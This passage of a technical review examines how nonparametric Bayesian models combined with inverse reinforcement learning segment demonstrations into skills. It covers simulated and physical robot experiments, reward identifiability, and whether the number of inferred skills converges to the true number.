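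With the true dynamics, the excess is much larger in the two continuous tasks than in the two earlier ones. With the learned dynamics, the boat's excess is still much larger, but the arm's excess of 5.8 skills is about the same as the driving test's 6.0. The continuous tasks differ from the earlier ones in several ways, including the IRL method, the features and, for the boat, the number of demonstrations, so the results don't show which change caused the larger excess.

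Ranchod concluded from the driving and boat segmentations that NPBRS had mostly divided true skills into several versions, which he attributes to the many rewards that can explain the same behaviour. The boat results suggest that this splitting can be extensive. The true demonstrations averaged 3.75 switches, but the inferred ones averaged 14.2 with the true dynamics. Ranchod's sample for this case has the same four labels in the same order as the truth, so either it is much better than average or it leaves the shortest segments unlabelled. NPBRS still earned 88 per cent of the points, since switching between two versions of the same aim does not lose any.

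The arm results suggest that the model failed to share skills fully across demonstrations. An average demonstration had 9.1 switches, which gives about ten segments and at most that many different skills. The library had 15.4 skills, so some must have been missing from some demonstrations, even though every demonstration showed the same routine. A beta process with c = 1 tends to favour this outcome, but the test can't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the search.

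A model can also find about the right number of skills and still segment the demonstrations poorly. The single-state version found 3.4 skills in the driving test and 2.6 in the quadcopter test, much closer to the true three than NPBRS came, but it switched between skills 45 and 89 times per demonstration. Katupilla and Lakshminath had a similar result in 2026 when they grouped whole demonstrations from three kinds of simulated expert. They report finding the right number of groups in every run, but many demonstrations were in the wrong group.

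### How majority labels hide splitting

In his sample segmentations, Ranchod labels an inferred skill with the letter of a true skill if more than half of the inferred skill's time steps overlap with that true skill. For example, three inferred skills that each lie mostly within B are all labeled B. This makes the pictures easier to read, but splitting a true skill into several inferred ones never counts as an error. A model that gave every time step its own skill would match the true letters perfectly.

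The adjusted Rand index, which Katupilla and Lakshminath used, does penalise splitting. It measures how often two groupings agree on whether each pair of items belongs together, corrected for chance so that identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0. If a model divides each of three equally long true skills into three equal parts, majority naming gives every time step the correct letter, but the adjusted Rand index is only about 0.40. Katupilla and Lakshminath's groupings scored 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another.

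Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, used the same index to score boundaries, comparing inferred intervals with the true ones on a five-by-five grid where the reward changed five times in 50 steps. They repeated the test with ten random sets of rewards. With a million demonstrations, the method scored 0.73 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and found an average of 3.5 switches. With eight million, it found all five and scored 1 every time.

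These results don't make their method a rival to NPBRS, because it needs far more data and the reward in their tests changes at the same times in every demonstration. But their scores show how accurate the boundaries are and how much that varies, which Ranchod's tables do not. Their method also errs in the opposite direction, finding too few switches when data are scarce, because it looks for the smallest number that can explain the behaviour.

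### How demanding were the tests?

The driving and boat demonstrations suit the model unusually well. Ranchod switched aims at random, with a bias towards keeping the current one, as the sticky part of the model assumes people do. His demonstrators also pursued separate reward functions, as the model assumes. Testing under these conditions is still useful, because NPBRS isn't guaranteed to find a good explanation even when its assumptions are true. But these tests don't show how well it handles people who switch aims for a reason. The arm test is a partial exception, since the arm switched at its goals, but its score is doubtful.

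The aims in the first two tests are also easy to tell apart. A driver trying to hit cars will act differently from one trying to avoid them almost every time a car is near. Ranchod expects that with a larger library of similar skills, NPBRS would probably explain the behaviour with a different combination of skills and put the segment boundaries elsewhere.

The tests also don't show whether the beta process was a good choice of prior, because all the rival versions used it too. With about seven switches among three aims, nearly every driving demonstration would have included all three, so giving each demonstration its own skill list would have made almost no difference. One set of transition probabilities also generated all the demonstrations, so a sticky HDP-HMM with a single transition matrix would have suited them at least as well.

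The replay was also easier because Ranchod scored NPBRS on the same demonstrations it had learned from, and the inferred labels determined when each skill started and stopped. A robot would need some other way to decide when to switch skills. An extra skill fitted to one short stretch of a recording could also do well when replayed on that stretch, so over-splitting may even have improved the scores.

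Testing on new demonstrations would remove part of this advantage. Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 demonstrations of a simulated task with two known aims, divided them into five parts, and tested their model on each part after fitting it to the other four. On robot recordings, however, they found that adding aims kept improving the fit to new data even after the segments had become too short to interpret. Testing on new data is therefore no substitute for comparing the results directly with the true skills when those are available.

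Ranchod argues that NPBRS needs little data, since 16 demonstrations were enough. But the driving set contains 8,000 recorded actions, about 2,700 for each aim, which is a lot for a person operating a robot by keyboard.

No independent group appears to have repeated these tests. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) also combines nonparametric Bayesian segmentation with IRL, but demonstrates its method on a different task, set in four rooms. In 2026, Sheng and colleagues compared their method with several others but not with NPBRS, so there is still no direct comparison between NPBRS and the newer methods on the same demonstrations.

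## What did these models recover on physical robots?

Researchers have evaluated these models on physical robots by comparing the segments with a person's labels, counting the commands an operator needs, or checking whether the robot finishes the task. They can't compare the results with a true reward function because there isn't one when the demonstrator is human.

### Filling in a survey

In 2012, Niekum and colleagues taught a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, to fill in a survey on a whiteboard. The robot had to take a marker from its container and draw an X in the box for "robot", ignoring the boxes for "male" and "female". It used printed tags to locate the container and the boxes, whose positions changed between layouts. The teacher moved the robot's arm by hand to give seven demonstrations, two in each of three layouts and one in which the arm lifted the marker above the robot's head.

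The BP-AR-HMM, which combines the beta-process prior with linear rules of motion, divided most of the recordings into reaching for the marker, grasping and lifting it, and drawing the X. It assigned the overhead lift its own skill in all 50 trial segmentations, although only one recording contained that lift. But it assigned reaching and drawing to the same skill, because the hand's position changed in statistically similar ways in both. In three recordings it also found a short extra skill at the start, apparently a purposeless twitch in the shoulder joint when the teacher first touched the arm.

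The separate step that infers the target of each reach plots where every segment ends relative to each object and the robot's torso, then looks for clusters. The Xs are in different places on the whiteboard but all end at about the same position relative to the "robot" box. This step again separated drawing from reaching.

Each segment then becomes a dynamic movement primitive, a rule for moving the hand that works like a damped spring. Leaving out a factor that sets the speed, the acceleration is

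v̇ = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)p + K f(p),

where x is the hand's position, v its velocity, x₀ its starting point and g its goal. K and D are the spring's stiffness and damping, and p is a clock that falls from 1 to 0. The function f, fitted to the demonstrated segment, gives the path its shape and fades as p approaches 0. What remains is a spring pulling the hand to g, so the movement always ends at the goal, even if the goal has moved.

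In a new layout, the robot chooses the demonstration with the most similar starting layout, shifts each goal along with its object, and runs the primitives in the demonstrated order. It completed the survey in three new layouts. A simulated robot given five demonstrations of stacking one block on another had also placed the block in five new layouts, though in one the top block fell off because the camera had seen only part of the block underneath.

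### Assembling a table

A year later, Niekum and colleagues gave the PR2 the harder task of attaching a leg to a small Ikea table. The robot had to pick up the leg, insert its screw into a hole, switch arms, hold the tabletop still and turn the leg until it was tight. The teacher gave eight demonstrations.

Similar movements with different purposes are a bigger problem here. A small twist of the wrist during a grasp can follow almost the same rule of motion as the twist that screws in the leg. If both belong to one node of the task graph, the robot may choose the wrong twist when it reaches that node. The researchers therefore split a node when the preceding movement predicted a difference in the object involved, the next movement, or how long the movement lasted.

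They tested four ways of choosing the next movement, with ten trials each. A trial succeeded if the leg stood by itself when the robot let go. The operator could help by moving an object or the robot's hand up to 5 cm at a time.

| How the robot chose the next movement | Leg straight and close | Leg far away | Leg at a difficult angle | Assists per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all movements | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – |
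| From the task graph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – |
| From the graph with split nodes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.9 |
| From the split graph, after two corrections | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 |

The first three methods used the same segmentation, so the improvement from no successes to seven came entirely from how the robot sequenced the movements. When every movement was available at every step, the robot often chose an unsuitable one or repeated the same one forever. The unsplit graph prevented this repetition, but the robot still frequently chose unsuitable movements because some nodes contained movements with different purposes.

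A correction works like an additional demonstration. When something goes wrong, the operator stops the robot with a button and shows it the rest of the task by hand. The researchers gave two corrections, one for a missed grasp and one for a leg that was too far away to grasp at its center of balance. From the second, the robot learned to grasp the near part of the leg, pull it closer and grasp it again. The researchers then resegmented all the recordings from scratch and rebuilt the graph.

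Corrections helped most in situations like the ones that had prompted them. Successes rose from none to two when the leg was distant, and assists fell from eight to four when it was at a difficult angle. With the leg straight and close, assists rose from five to six. Most of the remaining assists were for small errors while inserting the screw. Further corrections did not reduce these errors, which seemed random and so had no pattern for the robot to learn.

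The success rates also depend heavily on the operator's help. Only one of the sixteen successes in the table needed no assists. Without help, the seven successes without corrections would all have been incomplete, or at least uncertain, assemblies.

### What a motion-based skill leaves out

In *Learning Grounded Finite-State Representations from Unstructured Demonstrations*, Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues (2015) write that this approach assumes repetitions of a subtask have similar motion statistics and that each takes place relative to an object or to the robot itself. The advantage, they point out, is that rules of motion are much simpler to model than policies and generally require less data.

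But a movement primitive includes no check that the movement achieved its purpose. If the gripper closes just beside the table leg, the primitive is complete because the hand has reached its goal, even though the robot is holding nothing. The task graph can send the robot to a recovery movement, but only if someone has already demonstrated the recovery and the graph's classifier has learned to recognise the situation.

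A robot also needs a measure of success to improve a movement by trial and error. In 2012, Niekum and colleagues suggested using IRL to derive a reward for each skill after segmentation. In NPBRS, the rewards also determine the segments.

### Making drinks from recovered rewards

Ranchod tested NPBRS on CHAMP, a seven-joint arm on a mobile base that stayed still during the experiment. He ran NPBRS on the eight drink demonstrations described at the start and compared the result with his own labels. The sequence he shows is for making a mocha and takes more than 300 commands. The inferred skills are in the same order as in his labels, apart from one extra segment, and every change of skill comes slightly early.

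The early switches come from the gripper command. Ranchod's version groups the command that closes the hand around the coffee with the movement towards the coffee, while NPBRS groups it with the next movement, which carries the coffee to the pot. This is reasonable for a reward-based model because, as with the simulated arm, the reward for carrying can be higher when the hand is closed, and the best first action is then to close it. A separate skill for the gripper would also require another switch, which the sticky prior makes less likely.

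NPBRS also found two skills for each container, one for moving there with an open hand and one with a closed hand. Ranchod had used a single label for both, although the operator approaches with an open hand to fetch a container and with a closed hand to put it back. These six skills, plus moving to the pot and pouring, make eight inferred skills for the mocha. Ranchod's list has seven labels, with only three for the containers and two for gripper skills that NPBRS did not find.

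After putting the cocoa back, the operator went to the sugar, but in every segmentation NPBRS inserted an additional segment in between, for moving to the coffee. When Ranchod ran the sugar skill from the cocoa's position, the planner's best action was to do nothing. He suggests that the sugar was too far away for the planner to find any reward within its limited number of steps. The coffee skill brought the arm close enough for the sugar skill to work. So the additional segment probably comes from the planner's limited horizon rather than an attempt by the operator to reach the coffee.

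Ranchod added the skills to the keyboard commands to see whether they were useful. A person could then choose a skill, such as moving to the sugar, instead of turning each joint five degrees at a time.

| Drink | Commands without skills | Commands with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar water | 101 | 5 |
| Coffee with sugar | 203 | 10 |
| Hot chocolate | 209 | 11 |
| Mocha | 336 | 16 |

Each ingredient takes five skills: go to the container, carry it to the pot, pour, bring it upright over the pot and put it back. Two ingredients should take ten commands, and three should take fifteen. The two drinks that contain cocoa take one more than this, presumably for the stop at the coffee on the way to the sugar.

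Sugar water was not one of the demonstrated drinks, although every demonstration included adding sugar. Making it shows that a person can use the skills for one ingredient separately. Sugar water is only a small step beyond the demonstrations, and Ranchod says he tested the skills in their original setting.

The person gives about 95 per cent fewer commands, but the arm still has to make the movements, so it may not finish any sooner. A large reduction is also easy to achieve here, because controlling seven joints separately from a keyboard is very laborious. A few hand-coded commands such as "go to the coffee" could give a similar reduction. Ranchod reports one count per drink but not the number of attempts or the failure rate, so we can't tell how reliably the skills worked.

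He also expects the skills to help automatic planning, because a planner would have far fewer sequences to search. For a mocha, he compares 7³³⁶ possible sequences without skills to 15¹⁶ with them. The 7 seems to count joints instead of commands. Using all sixteen commands, plus the eight skills in the second case, would give about 10⁴⁰⁵ and 10²². The reduction is enormous either way, but this experiment did not test planning, because a person chose the skills and their order.

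### Combining subgoals with force

Neither the drinks robot's state nor the PR2's recordings included force. In some tasks, leaving out force would hide most of the important information. Willibald and Lee taught a robot to pick up a plastic crate with a gripper that has no motor of its own. The robot has to press the gripper's sliding parts against the crate's wall and push them down against springs. It then presses two locking pins and turns the gripper upright while compressing a second set of springs. If the robot presses the pins too early, the sliding parts lock and the robot can't continue.

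Their model, called BNG-IRL, combines a subgoal with a typical range of features for each skill. To judge a possible subgoal g, it compares what the demonstrator did with the best route from the same state:

ε = Q_demo(s, a, g) / V*(s, g).

The numerator is the value of taking the recorded action and then continuing as the demonstrator did, and the denominator is the value of the best route. Both use a reward of 1 for reaching g and 0 otherwise. If the demonstrator needed m steps and the best route needs n, the values are γᵐ⁻¹ and γⁿ⁻¹, so ε is γᵐ⁻ⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a subgoal scores 1 if the demonstrator took the best route to it and 0.81 if they took two extra steps.

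This differs from Michini and How's model, which scores each action separately. Suppose someone walks past a shop, turns round at the corner and comes back to it. In that model, the first steps fit the shop as a subgoal because they lead towards it. But if the proposed subgoal is the end of the walk, the trip to the corner counts as a detour, which lowers the score of the early steps.

The candidates for g are the states in the recording. The model turns their scores into probabilities with a softmax and multiplies the result by a Gaussian distribution over the features:

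p(step i | skill k) = [exp(αεᵢ(gₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(αεᵢ(gⱼ))] × N(fᵢ | μₖ, Σₖ).

Here fᵢ contains the measured features at step i, such as the hand's distance from the crate and the force on it. The mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ describe what is normal for skill k. The covariance captures how features change together. When the gripper pushes down on a spring, for example, the force rises in proportion to the distance pushed, so a step with high force but little movement would not fit that skill.

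Since ε lies between 0 and 1, the subgoal can make a step at most e^α times as probable under one skill as under another, or about 148 times with α = 5. The features' influence has no such limit. If three independent features are each two standard deviations from the mean of one skill and exactly at the mean of another, and the spreads are equal, the step is about 400 times as probable under the second skill. With the twelve features recorded for the crate, force and position could often outweigh the subgoal.

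The model's prior is Michini and How's clustering rule, with no Markov chain. The model also deletes any skill that does not occur in every demonstration. This makes sense for several recordings of one routine, but the beta process does the opposite and gives each demonstration its own list of skills. The model would not be able to keep a skill for fetching coffee if it were applied jointly to the eight drink demonstrations, because three of the drinks contain no coffee.

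### How accurate were the segments?

Willibald and Lee scored the segments against reference labels. They first simulated a single demonstration in which a robot approached a box, pushed it off a table, continued to a turning point and moved back. They compared their model with clustering on features alone, Michini and colleagues' subgoal model, a method that detects sudden changes in force, and one that approximates the path with as few straight lines as possible. On the real robot, they used three demonstrations of the crate task and compared their model with only the last two methods.

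They used several measures of agreement. Accuracy is the percentage of time steps with the right label. The edit score compares the order of the segments and penalises extra or missing ones. The F1 score counts a segment as correct if it overlaps enough with a true segment of the same kind, and it also penalises extra or missing segments. The table gives F1 for required overlaps of 10, 25 and 50 per cent.

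| Test | Method | Accuracy | Edit | F1 at 10 / 25 / 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated box | BNG-IRL | 89.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 / 80.0 / 80.0 |
| | Features alone | 79.5 | 57.1 | 100 / 75.0 / 75.0 |
| | Subgoals alone | 41.8 | 4.7 | 85.7 / 57.1 / 0 |
| | Changes in force | 77.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 / 66.7 / 66.7 |
| | Straight lines | 73.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 / 75.0 / 75.0 |
| Real crate | BNG-IRL | 74.9 | 67.9 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 74.1 |
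| | Changes in force | 61.5 | 46.8 | 58.8 / 44.1 / 34.5 |
| | Straight lines | 55.6 | 44.8 | 64.2 / 64.2 / 32.1 |

In the simulation, BNG-IRL labelled more time steps correctly than either the subgoal model or feature clustering, the two methods it combines. The subgoal model put most of the recording into one skill whose target was the last state, because many single actions seemed to lead there. Feature clustering grouped the movements before and after the push together because they involved similar forces, and it missed the turning point. BNG-IRL found all four phases, but given that, its F1 score of 80 implies six segments, so it still divided the demonstration too finely.

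Willibald and Lee say that their model also did best on average at the segment level, but this depends on how the scores are averaged. Weighting the edit score and the three F1 scores equally gives 76.8 for clustering on features and 76.7 for BNG-IRL. With one demonstration, even a larger difference would be weak evidence.

On the real robot, BNG-IRL did better than both alternatives on every measure. But it uses all three demonstrations together, while the alternatives segment each one separately, so its advantage could come from pooling the demonstrations, from the features or from the subgoals. Clustering the features of all three demonstrations would have helped to separate these explanations, particularly since clustering came so close to BNG-IRL in the simulation.

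Results from a different robot, which learned to place one object on another from a single demonstration, show how much the features affect the segment boundaries. Willibald and Lee included the distance between the gripper's fingers and whether it was holding something. The model found six skills, several of which had subgoals close together near an object and differed mainly in the gripper's state. NPBRS merged short gripper segments like these into the neighbouring movements.

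### From segments to a working robot

For each skill, the crate robot learns a separate rule that gives a velocity and a force for each position of the hand, rather than planning with the inferred subgoal rewards. The subgoal determines when the robot should move on to the next skill. If the robot completes the task, that is evidence that the subgoals are good places to switch skills, but little evidence about whether the rewards could have produced the movements.

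Three demonstrations were enough to recover the five main phases, but not always to learn the right force. In the fourth skill, the robot pressed too weakly to compress the springs fully, so a person had to help push. After the researchers added a recording of this assisted attempt to the training data, the robot commanded more force.

A comparison involving failed attempts shows more directly what segmentation contributed. Willibald and Lee recorded 22 successful executions and 40 in which they had caused a problem, such as pulling the gripper away or locking its slides. Their detector learns the usual force at each position and raises an alarm if the measured values stay outside the normal range for 300 milliseconds. With a separate model for each skill, it correctly classified every execution they evaluated. With one model for the whole task, it missed every locked slide and every misplaced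 crate, and classified none of the successful executions correctly. (The 22 successes are not a success rate, because the researchers caused the failures on purpose.)

### Boundaries, rewards and task success

The robot experiments support different conclusions because they measured different things.

| Task | Boundaries | Rewards | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard and table | inspected, without a score | none inferred | 3 new layouts completed; 9 of 10 tables at best, nearly all with help |
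| Drinks | inspected against hand labels | used to move the arm in the original setting | fewer commands, but no success rate |
| Crate | scored against labels | subgoals used to decide when to switch | completed after refinement, but no success rate |

Only the crate experiment measured the accuracy of the boundaries, and only the drinks experiment tested whether a physical robot can act on the recovered rewards. The table-assembly trials give the clearest success rates, but they tested skills without rewards. None of the experiments varied segmentation accuracy to see how the success rate changed, so we can't tell from them how accurate the boundaries need to be. The drinks robot could tolerate gripper commands on the wrong side of a boundary, but pressing the crate gripper's pins one phase too early would stop the task.

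## Are the inferred skills and rewards the demonstrator's own?

NPBRS found at least twice as many skills as the simulated demonstrators had. More recordings or a better sampler might fix this, but only if the recordings contain enough information about the skills. A quantity is identifiable if different values always give different probabilities for the data. If it isn't identifiable, several values fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

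The policies and switching probabilities can be identifiable when the rewards are not. Even if all three are identifiable, the model may infer the wrong number of skills.

### Can recordings determine the policies?

Suppose a walker can go north or east, and flips a fair coin before every step to choose between two skills. One skill goes north with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Every step then goes north with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier steps. The recordings would have the same distribution if one skill always went north and the other always went east, or if the walker had a single skill with no preference. If the walker instead keeps each skill for a while, stretches of mostly north steps alternate with stretches of mostly east steps, and the recordings provide evidence about the two skills.

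*Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives a form of a theorem by Kruskal that makes this precise. It concerns three observed variables that are independent of one another once we know a hidden variable. For each observed variable, write a table of probabilities with one row per hidden state. The joint distribution of the three variables determines all the tables, apart from the names of the hidden states, if

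1. every hidden state has a positive probability,
2. the rows of two of the tables are linearly independent, and
3. no two rows of the remaining table are the same.

Three consecutive observations in an HMM fit this description, because they are independent once we know the middle state. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) used Kruskal's work to recover known identifiability results for HMMs and strengthen some of them. For three steps of a stationary chain, the theorem's conditions hold if every skill occurs, the transition matrix is invertible, and no skill's action probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

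The coin-flipping walker fails because both rows of the transition matrix are (0.5, 0.5). Sticky chains have no such problem, since a transition matrix is always invertible when every staying probability is above a half. But two skills with the same policy break the last condition however sticky the chain is. (These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and longer stretches of data can identify some models that three steps cannot.)

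Demonstrations are more complicated than a plain HMM, because each action depends on the state as well as the skill, and then changes the state. A result from economics is closer to this case. In *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*, Hu and Shum (2012) consider an agent whose choices and visible circumstances are recorded, but whose choices also depend on an unrecorded variable that persists over time. In one of their examples, a firm's investment and capital stock are known but its productivity is hidden. In a demonstration, the action and the state are recorded and the skill is hidden.

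Hu and Shum show that four consecutive observations are enough to determine how the visible and hidden variables evolve together if the rule governing them doesn't change over time, and that five are enough if it does. The other conditions broadly require the visible variables to respond strongly enough to the hidden one. When these conditions hold, the result covers both the policies and the switching probabilities, even if the next skill depends on the previous state and action.

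All these theorems assume that we know the exact distribution of the data, but for the drinks robot we have only eight recordings. They contain roughly 1,900 commands, so they visit at most about 1,900 of some 1.8 billion states. Anything the model implies about the other states comes from the reward features.

There is even less data for estimating the switching probabilities. For the mocha recording, NPBRS used eight skills and switched between them about 15 times. The transition rows have 8 × 7 = 56 free probabilities, so most of them must stay close to the prior. *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2020) notes that short time series often contain too little data to identify an HMM's parameters.

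### Does a policy determine a reward?

Now suppose we know a skill's policy exactly. Three places, A, B and C, lie in a row. The walker can stay at A or move to B, and from B can return to A or move to C, where the task ends. Reaching C gives a reward of 10, and all other rewards are 0. Let γ = 0.9 and τ = 2.

Choose any number Φ(s) for each place, with Φ(C) = 0 because the task ends there, and replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ by

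R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The table uses Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = 0.

| Step | R | Value under R | R′ | Value under R′ | Probability under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.14 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.86 |
| B back to A | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 | 0.02 |
| B to C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The two rewards produce identical action probabilities, although they suggest quite different aims. Under R the walker wants to reach C, while under R′ it receives 9 for reaching B, a penalty for turning back, and nothing for reaching C.

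This happens because the added terms cancel along any path. The step into B adds γΦ(B), and the step out of B, discounted once more, subtracts the same amount. Over a whole path, only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the starting state. The value of every action in s therefore falls by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between values in the same state.

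Changing a reward in this way is called potential-based reward shaping. For a softmax policy with known τ, γ and dynamics, it is the only change to a reward over states and actions that leaves the policy the same. If two rewards give the same action probabilities, their Q-values can differ only by an amount Φ(s) that is the same for every action in a state. Substituting that difference into the equation for Q gives the formula above, with Φ(s′) averaged over the possible next states. If τ is unknown, the scale of the reward is ambiguous too, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing τ by ten leaves the policy the same.

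Restricting the reward can reduce the ambiguity. Under R′, the reward for arriving at A is 0 from A and −10 from B, so R′ depends on more than the place the walker reaches. A model whose rewards depend only on that place, such as a weighted sum of that place's features, can't represent R′.

But this restriction is enough here only because the walker can turn back. If the walker had to continue from B to C, R′ would become a plain reward of 9 for reaching B and would still give the same policy as a reward of 10 for reaching C.

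A second environment can settle that case. If a door is added that leads straight from A to C, a walker with the reward for C takes it with probability 0.79, compared with about one in 77 million for a walker with the reward for B. Similarly, recordings with the containers in new places would help to distinguish a reward for reaching the coffee from a reward for reaching that side of the table.

New layouts don't help if a reward can depend on the states both before and after a step. The shaping formula would then give the door a reward of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the two policies would be the same again.

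An analyst can also remove the ambiguity with a normalisation, for example by setting the reward for one action in each state to zero. Setting the rewards for staying at A and turning back at B to zero leaves only R. This answer is unique but may be wrong, because the analyst would get R even if the walker had faced a fine for turning back.

Ranchod writes that the rewards NPBRS finds are unlikely to resemble the demonstrators' original rewards, because IRL is only meant to reproduce behaviour. This mismatch does not harm the segmentation, since two rewards with the same policy give every labelling the same probability. But it is risky to infer a demonstrator's aims directly from the reward weights.

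### Does the number of skills settle on the true one?

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the truth as the data grow. The best-known warning about estimating the number of hidden groups concerns the Dirichlet process mixture, a simpler model than an HMM. This model clusters observations without regard to their order, as Choi and Kim did with whole demonstrations.

*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) applies a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its clusters are normal distributions with variance 1, so one cluster describes the data perfectly. Even so, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster tends to zero as the data accumulate.

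This happens because the prior barely penalizes small extra clusters. With a concentration of 1, the prior probability that all n observations belong to one cluster is 1/n. The probability that one particular observation is alone and the rest share a cluster is much lower, 1/(n(n − 1)). But any of the n observations could be the one alone, so these arrangements have a total probability of 1/(n − 1). With 1,000 observations, the prior probability of a single stray observation is 1/999, compared with 1/1,000 for none.

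The stray observation hardly affects the fit either. In the limit, it multiplies the probability of the data by 0.71 at worst. Miller and Harrison show from these arrangements alone that the posterior probability of one cluster can't converge to more than 0.74. Including small clusters of two, three and more observations lowers this bound to zero.

Miller and Harrison prove a more general result in a second paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013): for many kinds of data, including most discrete kinds, the posterior does not concentrate on the true number of components. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the result to other priors. The Dirichlet process still estimates the overall distribution of the data very well, and Miller and Harrison object only to using it to count components. For counting,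 they suggest putting a prior directly on the number of components.

Those proofs assume a fixed concentration parameter. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that inferring the parameter from the data can restore consistency. As the amount of data grows, the inferred concentration approaches zero, which makes new clusters less and less probable. The paper's main theorem requires components that do not overlap, so it usually doesn't apply to skills. In the earlier example of a walker heading for two corners, both skills often led east.

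### What changes in a hidden Markov model?

Miller and Harrison's theorem doesn't automatically apply to the models used for demonstrations. It concerns priors that ignore the order of the observations, whereas in an HMM, assigning a single stray time step to an extra skill requires two switches, one into that skill and one back.

A rough calculation suggests that stickiness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The calculation uses the sticky prior with α = 5 and κ = 45, and a recording that really contains one skill. That skill has 80 per cent of the weight in β, and an unneeded skill has 10 per cent. In a long recording, the labellings with one stray step together have about 4 per cent of the prior probability of the labelling with none. This share doesn't shrink as the recording gets longer, because a stray step becomes less probable at any given time but could occur at more times.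 The beta process has a similar property across recordings. With c = 1, the expected number of skills that occur in only one demonstration is M, however many demonstrations there are. These properties give no reason to assume consistency, though they don't prove inconsistency.

Results are firmer for HMMs with a fixed maximum number of states. If the maximum is too high, the model can represent one true state as several copies. Suppose a driver's skill of hitting cars has two copies, each with the original's policy and probabilities of switching to the other skills. The segments that use this skill can then be divided between the copies in any proportion. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) shows that such splitting does not change the probability of the observations, whatever the length of the recording. The data can determine how often the copies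 occur in total, but not how often each one occurs.

The true number of states can still be estimated. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (Gassiat and Rousseau, 2012) does this by leaving out states that hardly ever occur, merging those whose observations have nearly the same distribution, and counting the groups that remain. It proves that this count converges to the true number under certain conditions on the prior. One version requires the Dirichlet weights in each transition row to add up to more than k(k + d − 1), where k is the maximum number of states and d is the number of parameters for each state. With a maximum of ten states and two parameters for each, the total must exceed 110. The theorem also assumes the same prior for every row, which excludes the sticky models, where each row's prior favours staying in that row's own state.

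Another approach is to choose a prior that empties the surplus states. In *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2016), van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues prove that this can work when some of the Dirichlet weights are large and the rest small. They consider the plain HDP-HMM poorly suited to counting states, because small variations in the data lead it to use too many states and switch too often. Stickiness reduces the rapid switching but does not guarantee a consistent count.

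Even a prior designed to keep states apart can leave the number of states very uncertain. In one analysis in *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024), the most probable number was three, with a posterior probability of only 0.13. Every number from four to seven had a probability of about 0.10 or 0.11.

None of these theorems covers the sticky HDP-HMM or the BP-HMM with a reward for each skill, so we can't assume that the average of 7.8 inferred skills would approach three with more driving data. That average depends on the model, the search and the data.

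### Why might NPBRS split skills?

Ranchod attributed the splitting to equivalent rewards but did not test this explanation against others. No one else appears to have tested it either, so what follows is based on reasoning, not experiments.

Equivalent rewards can't fully explain duplicate skills. If two rewards lead to the same policy, adding the second doesn't make the recorded actions any more probable, and the prior penalizes the extra skill. Something else must create the second copy or prevent the sampler from removing it. The ambiguity does explain why two copies of a skill can have very different reward weights, which can make it hard to see that they are copies.

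The missing penalty for complexity could cause this. Suppose one true skill produced 2,700 actions, about as many as each aim in the driving test, and its reward has four weights. If we divide those actions at random into two groups and fit a reward to each, the four additional weights will fit some of the noise. On average this raises the log likelihood by about 2, which makes the actions about 7 times as probable. The Bayesian information criterion would penalize the four additional weights by a factor of about 7 million, so it would almost always rule out the split. NPBRS has no such penalty. It also relabels the actions to suit the two rewards instead of dividing them at random, which increases the gain.

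Poor mixing could preserve copies even when the model gives them low probability. Van Havre and colleagues had trouble with mixing even in finite HMMs with a few hundred observations. They ran chains in parallel under several priors so that the chains that moved easily could improve mixing in the others.

Choosing runs with a high likelihood, and therefore more skills, may not explain the averages. If Ranchod averaged over all ten runs from which he chose the best, his choice affected only the segmentations he shows.

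The features may also be inadequate. Miller and Harrison warn that estimates of the number of components are likely to become much less accurate when the model is wrong. If no single set of weights can reproduce the demonstrator's policy, two rewards that each suit some situations will fit better, and more data would then strengthen the evidence for keeping both. This might contribute to the large excess in the boat and arm tests, where the features had to suit a planner with a short horizon. With human demonstrators, some mismatch between the features and the policy is almost certain.

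These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments could separate them.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for complexity | charge for each reward weight when comparing explanations | far fewer skills |
| Poor mixing | start the sampler from the true segmentation | it keeps the true number, with a higher score than other runs reach |
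| Selection by likelihood | choose the run by joint probability | fewer skills in the chosen run, but the same average |
| Inadequate features | use the features of the true reward | fewer skills, even with more data |

Starting the sampler from the true segmentation is especially informative because it shows whether an error comes from the search or the scoring. If the sampler starts with three skills and soon has eight, the scoring is at fault and a longer search will not help. The side bends missing from Fox and colleagues' results were an example of this.

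### Better ways to check the skills

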